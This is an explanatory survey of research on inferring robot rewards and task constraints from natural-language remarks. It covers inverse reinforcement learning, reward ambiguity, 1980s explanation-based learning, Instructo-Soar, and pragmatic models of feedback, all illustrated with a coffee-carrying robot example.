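# Learning rewards and task constraints from natural-language explanations and corrections

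## Rewards, constraints, explanations and corrections

Learning from natural-language explanations and corrections is a branch of robotics and machine learning. Researchers build systems that turn ordinary remarks, often complaints about something the machine has just done, into the objective the machine pursues or the limits it must respect. A machine that plans for itself usually needs a numerical goal, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes writing that goal by hand as very challenging for many complex tasks. Most users could not even start to write one, but nearly all of them can say what went wrong.

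Language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, have made the idea far more practical. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts several hundred preprints on "verbal feedback" and related ideas, compared with a handful in early 2020, though the count includes work on coding assistants and educational software as well as robots.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table to its owner. The arm swings towards a laptop on the table, and the owner calls out, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" Any person in the room would know what to do, but a robot, as engineers usually build one, would not. The owner's sentence comes from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from MIT and New York University whose method, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the list of things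 a robot's goal depends on.

### The goal as a weighted sum

A robot's planner works from a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment. In the coffee-carrying experiments in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), the state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, and seven for the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table. An action is a move the robot can make from a given state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In these experiments, each trajectory is 21 time steps long.

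Researchers call the full set-up a Markov decision process. It includes states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state (chance may play a part), and a reward function. The reward function gives each state or course of action a number, which the system tries to maximize. Many versions also include a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Nobody cares about the laptop's coordinates as such, so engineers first compute features from the state. A feature is a measurable property of the situation, such as the distance between cup and laptop. Each feature gets a weight, the number that says how much it counts and in which direction. The reward of a trajectory is then

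R = θ · Φ(trajectory) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where Φ(trajectory) is the list of features, each added up along the path, and θ is the list of weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a reward of this form, with the features known in advance, for tasks like driving, where a person would struggle to write down how the different aims trade off. Much later work kept the assumption.

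The cup example uses two features: the length of the path in metres, and the number of time steps the cup spends near the laptop. The straight path is 1 metre long, and the cup spends four steps near the laptop. A curved path is 1.5 metres long, and the cup spends no steps near it. Each metre has a weight of −1, since longer trips are worse.

| Path | Length | Steps near laptop | Reward if each near step weighs −0.5 | Reward if each near step weighs −0.1 |
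|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 4 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Curved | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The robot carries the coffee around the laptop when the laptop feature has the heavier weight, and takes a path half a metre shorter, past the keyboard, when it has the lighter one. If the laptop feature is left out, no choice of weights on the remaining feature will make the robot take the longer path *because of the laptop*.

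Some planners instead minimise a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. A constraint is a condition that behaviour must satisfy no matter how much reward breaking it would bring. It differs from a penalty, which enough reward from elsewhere can always outweigh.

### Four kinds of remark

People talk to robots in several ways, and a robot can learn different things from each. In an instruction, the speaker says what to do: "Carry the cup round the back of the table." In a description, the speaker says how good or bad something is and leaves the choice of action to the robot: "Coffee near the laptop is bad." In a correction, the speaker says how to change behaviour that they have just seen or that the robot has proposed: "Further from the laptop than that." A person can also correct a robot without words, by pushing its arm. In an explanation, the speaker says why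 behaviour is right or wrong: "That path was a mistake, because a spill would ruin the laptop."

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) formalizes instructions and descriptions. It treats an instruction as a partial policy, a choice of action for situations where that action is available. Its simplest simulated listener carries out the action if it can and otherwise picks one at random. When given a description, the listener discards every set of weights that conflicts with it. If somebody pushes the table against the wall, the instruction to go round the back becomes useless, but the description still counts against every path that passes near the laptop.

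A real sentence can fit more than one of these categories. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is grammatically an instruction, since it forbids an outcome. If someone shouts it at a robot arm that is already swinging the wrong way, it is also a correction. It implies a description too, that coffee on the laptop is very bad. The FLEX paper also treats it as an explanation, in which the speaker communicates both what matters (avoiding the laptop) and why (preventing damage). The "why" is somewhat doubtful, because the speaker never mentioned damage. A listener infers that reason from knowing what liquid does to electronics, and a listener without that knowledge would hear only a ban on one event.

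How long the remark should apply is also unclear. Tayal and colleagues classify spoken or written feedback by when it takes effect: it can define the task in advance, redirect a single attempt, or change the system's behaviour from then on. The owner's words fit any of the three. A robot could arguably obey them by steering round the laptop only this morning, or by never again carrying a drink over a computer.

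### Learning a reward from behaviour

Researchers had been learning rewards from actions for years before they tried learning them from free-form speech, and much of the mathematics carried over. For example, a robot's owner might take hold of its arm and guide a cup along a good path. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour of this sort, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the inverse problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

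Their paper takes the observed behaviour to be optimal, which people's behaviour rarely is. A hand slips, or a path that looked short turns out not to be. Most later methods therefore use a noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it in the form that the FLEX and Masked IRL researchers still use:

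p(trajectory) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(trajectory))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all possible trajectories gives the actual probabilities. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

The two paths above illustrate the inference if we assume they are the only ones possible. If the owner holds the heavier laptop weight, −0.5, the curved path beats the straight one by 1.5 units of reward, so the owner would demonstrate it about 82% of the time. With the lighter weight, −0.1, the curved path is slightly worse, but the owner would still choose it about 48% of the time. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to the two weights should, by Bayes' rule, raise the probability of the heavier one to about 63% after one curved demonstration and about 75% after a second. The evidence builds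 up slowly, even with only two candidate weights.

The method can predict the routes that real drivers take. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, and described every route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the route their model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver had taken, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. The taxi data cannot show whether the weights were the drivers' reasons for choosing their routes.

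Skalse and Abate analysed how wrong the model's assumptions can be before the inferred reward is also wrong. Some errors do little harm, but a slight mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, can produce a very large error in the reward.

### One path, several reasons

Even with a perfect model of human choice, behaviour would not fully determine the reward, because different rewards can favour the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three sources of it. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. And two rewards that differ in substance may both be maximised by the behaviour the person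 happened to show.

The noisily rational model deals with the first of these, since under a constant reward a careful demonstration would be no more likely than a clumsy one. It deals less well with scale. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the reward by a number β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The reward weights and β only appear multiplied together, so the model predicts the same choices for a careful person with mild preferences as for a careless person with strong ones.

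For the robot with the cup, however, the main problem is the last source. In the standard example, given by Hwang and colleagues, a person guides the arm and its cup along a path that bends away from the laptop and towards the person waiting for it. From that one demonstration, the robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the person, do both, or move in curves. Three reward functions can all rank the demonstrated path first: one with a negative weight on closeness to the laptop, one with a positive weight on closeness to the person, and one with a positive weight on curvature.

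As long as nothing moves, it makes no difference which of the three rewards the robot has learned. If the laptop is moved to the person's side of the table, however, the first reward bends the path away from the person, the second sends the coffee straight over the keyboard, and the third allows any bend. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for the standard models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity causes no problems if the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will carry over to a new environment. A household robot's environment changes whenever someone moves things around.

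The FLEX paper gives an example in which a robot carries coffee near a laptop, and a phone lies so close to the laptop that any path avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone. The robot's reward has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone. The user sees a good trajectory and has no complaint, so the missing feature goes unnoticed. If the laptop is then removed and the phone stays, nothing in the reward keeps the coffee away from the phone.

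Researchers usually respond to this ambiguity in two ways. The first is to use a tie-breaking rule. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that set the observed behaviour as far apart as possible from the alternatives, while Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution that adds no preference beyond what the demonstrations require. These rules give the algorithm a definite answer, but they don't reveal what the person meant. The second is to collect more and better data. Demonstrations with the laptop in many different places would distinguish the three rewards, but Hwang and colleagues object that demonstrations take a lot of work to collect and that it is hard to get enough variety. A third option is to add a different source of information that removes some of the ambiguity the first source leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*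 (2022) notes that this idea motivates much work in the area.

### What words add, and what they need

The field rests on the claim that a person can say in words what matters and why, while a demonstration only shows how. After hearing "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot has little reason to keep believing that its owner prefers curved paths. Without that sentence, it might need a dozen demonstrations with the furniture rearranged to learn the same thing. Sumers and colleagues point out that speakers can also refer to things that are not present, and so can warn about rare or dangerous cases before the listener meets one. For example, an owner can mention the laptop while it is still in its bag.

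The sentence still gives no number, so it fits both −0.5 and −0.1. FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter, and learns the weights from demonstrations. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the method ignores "even further".

A deeper difficulty is that words must be interpreted. Jeon and colleagues ask what the reward of the sentence "Do not go over the water" is. A reward function applies to trajectories, not sentences, so inverse reinforcement learning cannot use the owner's sentence until somebody supplies a grounding, a link from the words to objects, features or actions that the system can measure or perform. In their scheme, a sentence stands for the set of trajectories that fit it, all equally likely, and the speaker tends to pick the sentence whose trajectories have the highest average reward. The robot can then treat speech as another noisily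 rational choice and apply the same Bayesian arithmetic as before.

The instruction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" has several possible groundings. It might allow every trajectory in which no coffee lands on the laptop, including a fast pass an inch above the keys with a steady hand, or only those that keep the cup well clear. A lid on the cup might be enough, and the instruction may or may not cover the phone too. Each grounding leads to a different reward. A misreading, an interpretation that departs from what the speaker meant in some situation the system may meet, can go unnoticed until that situation arises. Shorter remarks are more ambiguous. Hwang and colleagues note that a bare "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person, and they use the demonstration to determine which. Tayal and colleagues observe that more detailed wording does not necessarily improve the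 grounding, and that the mapping from words to task must be precise enough for the system to act on.

Researchers have built that mapping in quite different ways, and the choice fixes what a remark can change. A system can turn an utterance into:

- a general rule, which the program proves from a stock of facts about the subject;
- an estimate of what the speaker values, in the form of probabilities over the weights;
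- a list of relevant features, often a relevance mask, with a one for everything the remark is about and a zero for the rest;
- reward code, a reward function that a language model writes as a program;
- a change to the robot's current plan, which may leave the reward as it was;
- a formal constraint, which the planner may not trade away.

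## Explanation-based learning and the first programs that took advice

In the 1980s, several research groups wrote programs that could learn a general rule from a single example. Such a program uses stored facts about its subject to prove that the example is a case of the concept it has to learn. It then keeps the conditions that the proof relied on and drops everything else about the example. Researchers called the proof an "explanation" and the approach explanation-based learning.

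In explanation-based learning, the explanation comes from the program rather than from a person. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) defines it as a proof, built from the program's own rules, that an example satisfies the definition of a concept. People's remarks entered artificial intelligence separately, through research on programs that could take advice. In the 1990s, a simulated robot combined the two by trying to prove why each instruction it received was a good one.

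Most learning programs of the time looked for what many examples had in common. Mitchell and colleagues object that such programs cannot justify their conclusions. If ten safe stacks all happened to have a red box on top, they would support a rule about color as strongly as a rule about weight.

### Learning from one safe stack

The method needs four inputs. The smallest worked example, which Mitchell and colleagues adapted from earlier work on databases, is about when one object can safely stand on another.

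- The goal concept is what the program has to learn, with a definition that is correct but awkward to use. Stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile, or if x is lighter than y.
- The training example is a single case, in which a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 stands on a blue end table.
- The domain theory is the stock of rules and facts. Among other things, it says that weight is volume times density, that an object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and that an end table weighs 5 by default.
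- The operationality criterion says which terms the learned rule may use. Here it allows only terms that appear in descriptions of objects, such as volume and colour, and a few easy tests such as "less than".

Without the last input there would be nothing to learn, since the definition of the goal concept is already correct. The program can't apply that definition just by looking at a box, because the description of an object doesn't include whether it is lighter than a particular table.

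The program first proves that the example fits the definition. In the second step, called goal regression, it starts from the general statement that x is safe on y and works back through the same proof, recording the conditions x and y must meet for each rule to apply.

| Part of the proof | For the box and the end table | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the upper object | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | volume(x) × density(x) |
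| Weight of the lower object | 5, the default for an end table | 5, if y is an end table |
| Comparison | 0.1 is less than 5 | volume(x) × density(x) is less than 5 |
| Conclusion | The box is lighter, so the stack is safe | x is lighter than y, so the stack is safe |

The learned rule is:

If volume(x) × density(x) < 5 and y is an end table, then x is safe to stack on y.

The general rule leaves out the colours and owners of the two objects because no step of the proof used them. It keeps volume and density but not the box's particular values, since the proof only requires their product to be below 5. A program that looked for similarities would have had to try a vast number of simpler features, such as whether the two owners are of different sexes, before it reached that product.

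The rule is narrower than the definition it came from. It doesn't cover sturdy tables, on which anything can be stacked, because the proof used the "lighter" condition rather than the "not fragile" one.

For the robot carrying coffee, the example would be the bad path over the laptop. The domain theory would need to include the facts that an open cup can spill, that liquid falls and that liquid ruins electronics. The program could then use that one path to derive a rule against carrying any open container of liquid above any electronic device, which would also protect the phone next to the laptop. The owner's words, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", would do little more than mark the path as bad.

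### A valid proof from a wrong fact

The 5 in the learned rule is a default weight for end tables, and some weigh less. Suppose a fragile one weighs 3, and someone wants to stack a box on it with a volume of 8 and a density of 0.5. The box weighs 4, which is less than 5, so the rule classifies the stack as safe even though the box is heavier than the table. Every step of the original proof was valid, but the learned rule doesn't indicate that the 5 was a guess.

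Mitchell and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They listed inconsistent theories as a problem for future research and noted that defaults are common in many subjects. If the program knows the table's volume and density, it can derive one weight from those and another from the default, and the two may differ. The learned rule makes the problem a little worse because it doesn't use the table's measurements even when they are available.

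DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, replied in the next issue of the same journal and showed that the rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by being too specific. If the domain theory includes a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, the full theory can prove that an ashtray is safe on an end table. The learned rule can't if nobody has recorded the ashtray's density, because the proof from the first example happened to calculate weight from volume and density, and the rule kept that method.

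Their own program read stories, where the same fault was more obvious. In one story a man abducts a millionaire's daughter and telephones her father with his demands. The phone call is part of the proof that the plan works, since the father won't pay unless he knows the terms. A learner that follows the proof exactly therefore learns a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone. DeJong and Mooney wanted the program to replace such details with broader concepts it already had, so that the concept would also cover demands sent by ransom note or carrier pigeon. A robot that learned from one near miss with a laptop could make the same mistake if its proof used the height of that particular cup.

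### Is anything learned?

Although the learned rule already follows from the domain theory and the definition, the program gains something by storing it, because working out useful consequences takes effort. Mitchell and colleagues grant the objection that such a program learns nothing, but call it somewhat misleading. The best way to play chess follows from the rules, so anyone who knows the rules knows it in principle, yet a beginner still has more to learn.

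The reply holds for chess, where the rules define winning, but it is weaker for a household robot. Facts about coffee and electronics don't determine whether this owner cares more about the laptop or about getting the coffee hot. The method takes the goal concept as an input, and somebody has to supply it. Mitchell and colleagues list where the inputs come from among their open questions. They mention a proposal by one of them, Kedar-Cabelli, to derive an object's definition from its purpose. A cup for drinking from and a cup for display would then get different definitions, but a person would still have to supply the purpose.

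A second objection is that good domain theories are scarce. Mitchell and colleagues themselves think it unrealistic, for most real learning tasks, to assume that the program starts with a theory strong enough to prove its examples. No one can prove from economic theory why a share price doubled. Even a complete theory may be useless in practice. The rules of chess are sufficient to explain any opening move, but no program could finish the proof, nor could it derive the safety of a stack from quantum physics.

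Researchers had several answers to this. One was to use a weak theory to separate likely causes from unlikely ones. For example, the theory can suggest that a company's cash reserves might affect its share price and that its president's middle initial does not. Another was to combine proof with data. The program UNIMEM searched the voting records of members of the US Congress for patterns, such as midwestern members voting for farm subsidies, then tried to explain each pattern from a domain theory and discarded those it could not explain.

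DeJong and Mooney proposed a third answer, which was to use a rule's original proof to find the fault when the rule fails. Their example starts from ANALOGY, a program by Patrick Winston and others that learned what a cup looks like from a description of its function. ANALOGY counted an object as liftable if it had a handle, because suitcases have handles and people lift them. That rule would classify a small pail with a suitcase handle over the top as a cup, but the hand holding the handle would get in the way of drinking. After such a failure, a program could search its proof for the step that introduced the handle and narrow the rule there, instead of relearning it from new examples.

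At the time, DeJong and Mooney knew of no program that refined its rules in this way. Others developed the idea further. According to the *Publications* page of the University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab, the lab's later research on theory refinement, the repair of a faulty set of rules, grew out of its early work on explanation-based learning.

The third objection is that learned rules can slow the program down. Each rule saves the program from repeating a proof, but the program must also test that rule against every new problem. With enough rules, the testing can take longer than the proofs did. Steven Minton analysed this in 1990 as the utility problem. The operationality criterion should have prevented it, since its purpose is to keep learned rules quick to use, but DeJong and Mooney point out that a list of permitted terms can't guarantee this. For example, testing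 whether a statement is provable is quick for "2 + 2 = 4" but was hopeless in 1986 for Fermat's last theorem.

One remedy was to measure each rule's effect on speed. METALEX, a program that learned when to use each technique of integration in calculus, ran its problem solver with a candidate rule and checked whether the solver got faster. Engineers who built language parsers went further by replacing the original grammar with the specialised rules derived from it. The parsers became much faster but could no longer handle some sentences.

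### Advice that a program can follow

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that would accept statements in a formal logical language and deduce from them what to do. A user could then improve the program by telling it things, without rewriting it. In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. From statements about walking, driving and where the car is, the advice taker should deduce that the person must walk to the car and drive. The paper only described a design, and users would have had to give their advice in logic, not English.

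Much useful advice doesn't lead so directly to a plan. Jack Mostow studied this problem in the early 1980s with the card game Hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain penalty cards. An experienced player might tell a beginner to avoid taking points. This advice is sound, and a program given the rules can represent its meaning exactly, but the program still can't determine which card to play because taking points is not a property of any card in its hand.

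Before a program can follow the advice to avoid taking points, somebody has to work out which cards to play. A player takes points by winning a trick that contains them, and wins a trick by playing the highest card of the suit that was led. Avoiding points therefore means playing a card that somebody else will beat. The player can't see the cards still to come, so the best rule a program can carry out is to play a low card when the trick may contain points.

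Mostow called a procedure operational for a given agent and task if the agent can apply it to solve the task. Mitchell and colleagues took the term for their fourth input from him. Mostow's program FOO turned general advice about Hearts into operational form without looking at any example games. Ellman's survey *Explanation-Based Learning* (1987) discusses FOO and its successor BAR under the heading of operationalization, alongside programs that learned from examples.

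Mitchell and colleagues argue that a learner with sufficient advice does not, in principle, need examples, but that examples keep its work relevant. A program that tried to turn the definition of a cup into a list of visible shapes without seeing any cups would in effect be designing every possible cup, including many that nobody will ever make.

Like the Hearts advice, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names an outcome, while the robot's motors accept only positions and speeds. An operational version might be "hold the cup upright and keep it 30 centimetres from the laptop". Such a rule can fail to achieve what the advice intended, even when each step of the reasoning behind it looks sensible. A Hearts player who always plays low cards will be left holding the high ones at the end, when they are most dangerous, and a robot that keeps its distance from the laptop may still drip coffee on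 the cable.

### A robot that looks for the reason behind an instruction

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot that combines explanation-based learning with advice-taking. The robot is in a room with tables, coloured blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. An instructor types commands in English, and whenever the program cannot determine how to continue, it prompts the instructor for the next instruction.

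A robot that only memorised its instructions would learn very little. Huffman and Laird give the example of a robot that has to prop a door open. The instructor tells it to pick up a red block and put it by the door. A robot that memorised this would look for a red block every time, but an object of any colour or shape would do if it were heavy enough to hold the door. The instructor never mentioned weight, so the robot has to find that condition in its own knowledge.

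Instructo-Soar does so by simulation. Given an instruction, it works out which situation the instruction applies to, runs the instructed action in its internal model, and checks whether it achieves the goal. If it does, the simulated path proves that the instruction works, and the program keeps only the features the path depended on.

In the main demonstration, the instructor teaches the program to pick up a red block. The robot has to move to the yellow table, move its arm above the block, lower the arm, close the hand and raise the arm. Nobody has told the program what "pick up" is supposed to achieve, so on the first run it can't prove that any of these steps is useful and stores them by rote. When the instructor announces that the operation is finished, the program guesses that the goal is everything that has changed since the start, which includes standing at a table as well as holding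 the block in the air. The instructor can then remove the part about the table.

Once the program has a goal, it can go back and test each step. "Move to the yellow table" becomes a rule to move to whichever table the object is on, provided that the object is small and the gripper is open. The rule drops the color and adds a condition on size, which comes from the robot's knowledge that its gripper can't hold anything large. The robot can now pick up a green block from another table without further teaching.

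Huffman and Laird also taught the program the same task after removing facts about side effects that the proof needed, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The proof failed, so the program used rules of thumb to guess which relationships were important. The resulting rule was wrong because it covered only blocks instead of all objects and included blocks too large to grip. Before storing a guessed rule, the program showed it to the instructor, who could add or delete conditions.

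### "Never grasp green blocks"

Instructo-Soar handles prohibitions by the same method, except that it tries to show that an action leads to a bad result rather than a good one. When told never to grasp green blocks, it imagines a scene with a green block within reach, simulates the grasp, and checks the result for anything bad. If nothing it knows makes holding a green block bad, the proof fails. The program then asks why the action is prohibited, and what it learns depends on the reply.

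If the instructor says, "Trust me," the program assumes that the imagined end state, with a green block in the gripper, is itself bad. It learns only to reject grasping green blocks.

Alternatively, the instructor may say, "Green blocks are explosive." The program already has a rule that touching an explosive object can set it off, so this one fact completes the proof. It learns to avoid explosive objects, using green only as a sign that a block is explosive. If the instructor later mentions that blue blocks are explosive too, the robot will avoid them without being told not to touch them.

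This exchange connects the two meanings of "explanation". The person's explanation supplies a premise the program lacked, and the program's explanation is the proof it can then complete. This is why a correction that includes a reason can be more useful than "don't" alone. The benefit depends on the rules the program already had, however. Without a rule connecting explosives with danger, it could not have completed the proof even after the remark about green blocks.

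The ban was limited because Instructo-Soar could recognise a bad state once it got there, but did not work out in advance every route that might lead to one. If an instructor steered it through the separate movements of a grasp without using the word, it would close its gripper around an explosive block. Only then would it recognise the bad state, open the gripper and learn to reject that last movement in future. This limit would matter in a real kitchen, where some bad states, such as spilled coffee, can't be undone. Huffman and Laird considered having the robot simulate every action before taking it, but did not implement this. They thought it suitable for dangerous settings but too slow for safer ones under time pressure.

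Instructo-Soar would have other problems with the owner's shout. It accepted an instruction only when it had asked for one, so nobody could interrupt it mid-movement, although Huffman and Laird mention that a newer version had a simple form of interruption. It could not accept a condition on a whole route, such as crossing a room without walking on the carpet, and keeping a cup away from a laptop is the same kind of condition. The instructor also could not revise a ban, for example by adding after "Never grasp red blocks" that red blocks with safety signs were fine.

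The evidence for the method is a scenario of 100 instructions that Huffman and Laird wrote to exercise the program. The program demonstrated 17 of the 18 abilities they list and learned about 4,700 small rules. They present this as a test of breadth, which is fair because no standard tests for such a system existed. But the robot had perfect perception of a simple world where nothing moved unless the robot moved it, and nobody outside the project supplied instructions. It is unclear how often the proofs would have succeeded in a house.

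### What a language model replaces

A language model can now do much of the work that made these programs laborious to build. It can supply the facts in the domain theory, such as that coffee is wet and laptops are expensive, so engineers don't have to write them down. It also deals with English, which McCarthy avoided and which Huffman and Laird handled with fairly standard techniques, leaving difficult constructions aside. And it can suggest which details of an example matter, so some recent robot systems can generalise from one correction.

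A person still has to supply the goal, one of the four inputs. Another input, the operationality criterion, still applies as a practical limit on what the robot can sense and do, because a rule about "fragile electronics" is no use to a robot whose state contains only coordinates.

The language model does not supply the proof. The most similar program in the 1986 papers is ANALOGY, which accepted a suitcase handle on a cup. It had a library of annotated examples instead of general rules about stability or lifting, and it reasoned that a flat bottom makes a cup stable because a flat bottom makes a brick stable. Mitchell and colleagues call this a plausible explanation, not a proof, and say the program had no valid basis for generalising from it. ANALOGY generalised anyway, treating each link in the explanation as a universal law. A language model that goes from one spilled cup to "keep liquids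 away from electronics" is doing something similar with a far larger set of examples.

The loss may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because a proof is only as good as its premises. As the end table shows, those premises can be crude, and a model that has read about thousands of tables may well do better than a theory that assumes they all weigh the same. The more serious loss is that errors are harder to trace. When the stacking rule fails, an engineer can follow the proof back to the line that sets the weight at 5 and correct it, and every other rule derived from that line becomes suspect too. A language model can print reasons for its conclusion, but they may not be the reasons that produced it, and correcting one may not change the conclusion.

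## Inferring what a person values from what they say

A learner cannot deduce how much an owner cares about a laptop from facts about liquids and electronics, so several research groups have treated remarks as evidence about the speaker's preferences. The learner starts with a range of possible values for the weights θ and updates their probabilities after each remark, as it would after a demonstration. If the learner misjudges a remark, its estimate shifts the wrong way, but later remarks can correct it.

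### Praise, blame and what they are about

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, wanted a learner that could use whatever its teacher happened to type. Their program reduces each message to two things: its sentiment, a number for how pleased or displeased the writer sounds, and the features the message is about. It then assumes that

sentiment ≈ f · θ

where f lists how much of each feature the message refers to. Finding the weights that best fit many such messages is linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to scattered points. The Bayesian version also keeps track of how uncertain each weight still is.

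The program fills in f differently for different messages. "Good job" is about what the learner has just done, so f counts the features of its last trajectory. "You should have gone to the living room" is about something the learner didn't do, so f counts the features of that action. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names a feature directly.

With the settings Sumers and colleagues chose, a single clear remark has a very large effect. Each weight starts at 0 with a variance (a measure of spread) of 25, while the program assumes the sentiment score has an error variance of 0.5. One teacher typed that the light-blue squares were "high valued", which scored +13 and would move the weight for blue squares from 0 to about 12.7. Praise is much less precise. If the learner had collected equal numbers of blue squares and pink circles and earned a "good job" with the same score, both weights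 would rise to 12.5, whatever the teacher thought of pink circles.

The squares and circles come from a game that 104 pairs of people played over the internet. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. Of the 1,040 rounds, 63% contained praise or criticism, 34% contained descriptions, and only 6% contained a statement of what the learner should have done. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the score improved.

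The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach one of three programs.

| Learner | Average score, as % of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the original games | 44.3 |

The human learners had an advantage because they could see their score after each round. The literal program used keyword lists and an off-the-shelf sentiment scorer. The pragmatic program added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a message with no detectable sentiment as approval, so "top left" meant "top left is good", and it assumed that features nobody mentions are not worth having, so their weights should gradually decrease.

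Both assumptions suited the game but would be risky in a kitchen. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" contains no obvious word of praise or blame. If the scorer rated it neutral, the pragmatic program would record approval of the laptop as a place for coffee. Warnings are also often negative in sentiment, and the neural network mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

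### Remarks for now and remarks for later

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues asked when a helpful speaker should give an instruction and when a description. Their answer depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the remark. They score a remark as

U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The present reward is what the listener earns in the situation that the speaker and listener can both see. The future reward is the average over situations that nobody has seen yet. At H = 1 only the present reward counts, and at H = 4 the future reward makes up three quarters of the score.

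The setting is a mushroom-picking trip, where colour and pattern determine whether a mushroom is worth taking. A simulated guide with a horizon of 1 points the tourist to the best mushroom in view. With a longer horizon, the guide warns about blue mushrooms instead. With a still longer horizon, the guide talks about green mushrooms because greenness matters most in the patches ahead, even though it doesn't affect the current choice.

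People did much the same. In the experiment, 99 participants chose 2,772 remarks from drop-down menus for tourists who would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unseen ones. They favoured instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions otherwise, and 96 of the 99 used both. But they were more truthful than the theory predicted, regularly choosing an accurate description even when an exaggerated one would have led the tourist to better mushrooms.

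A listener can use this pattern in reverse. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present case, while a description suggests a preference that should carry over to other cases. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that estimates the horizon and the weights together. In unseen patches, it earned an average of 0.94 from people's remarks, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the words literally. A perfect chooser would earn 1.75. The joint listener did very slightly better than one that knew the true horizon, because people did not follow the theory exactly. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse.

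Because the coffee owner's shout has the form of an instruction, such a listener would probably take it as a remark about the current path and generalise from it cautiously. That caution seems wrong for laptops. The participants in the mushroom study had time to consider the tourist's itinerary before choosing from a menu, whereas someone shouting at a moving robot arm uses the shortest sentence available, so the sentence's form is weak evidence of how long the preference will last.

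### What a choice of words gives away

Speakers also reveal their preferences by what they choose to mention. In the standard example, from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a customer tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," which is also the expensive one. An assistant that only records which flight the customer took might conclude that this person likes JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. But the customer could have said "the expensive flight," so naming the airline instead suggests a preference for JetBlue.

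Lin and colleagues model the speaker as doing two things at once. With weight α, the speaker picks words that will get the right flight booked today. With weight 1 − α, the speaker picks words that describe their preferences in general. The probability of an utterance u, given the speaker's reward weights θ and the options on offer M, is

p(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

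The assistant then applies Bayes' rule to work back from the words to the weights.

Some invented numbers show what the second term adds. Suppose a customer is equally likely to care about JetBlue or to like expensive flights, and wants this flight in either case. Either phrase would get it booked, so a customer speaking only to get the flight uses each phrase half the time. A customer describing their preferences names the feature they care about nine times out of ten. If α is 0.5, the customer who cares about JetBlue says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the other customer says it with probability 0.3. Hearing "JetBlue" therefore raises the probability that the customer cares about JetBlue from 50% to 70%, and hearing it again in a similar situation raises it to about 84%. If α is 1, the words add no information beyond the choice of flight, and the probability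 stays at 50%.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers and gave one player in each pair a hidden list of eight weights over flight features. That player described the best of three flights to the other, and each game had up to six rounds with new flights. Some of the 2,568 messages identify a particular flight, such as "i like the flight that is $64", which is almost no help in choosing from the next set. Others express a general preference, such as "anything but american", and many do a bit of both. Even players who tried to describe everything they wanted left the trade-offs between features unclear.

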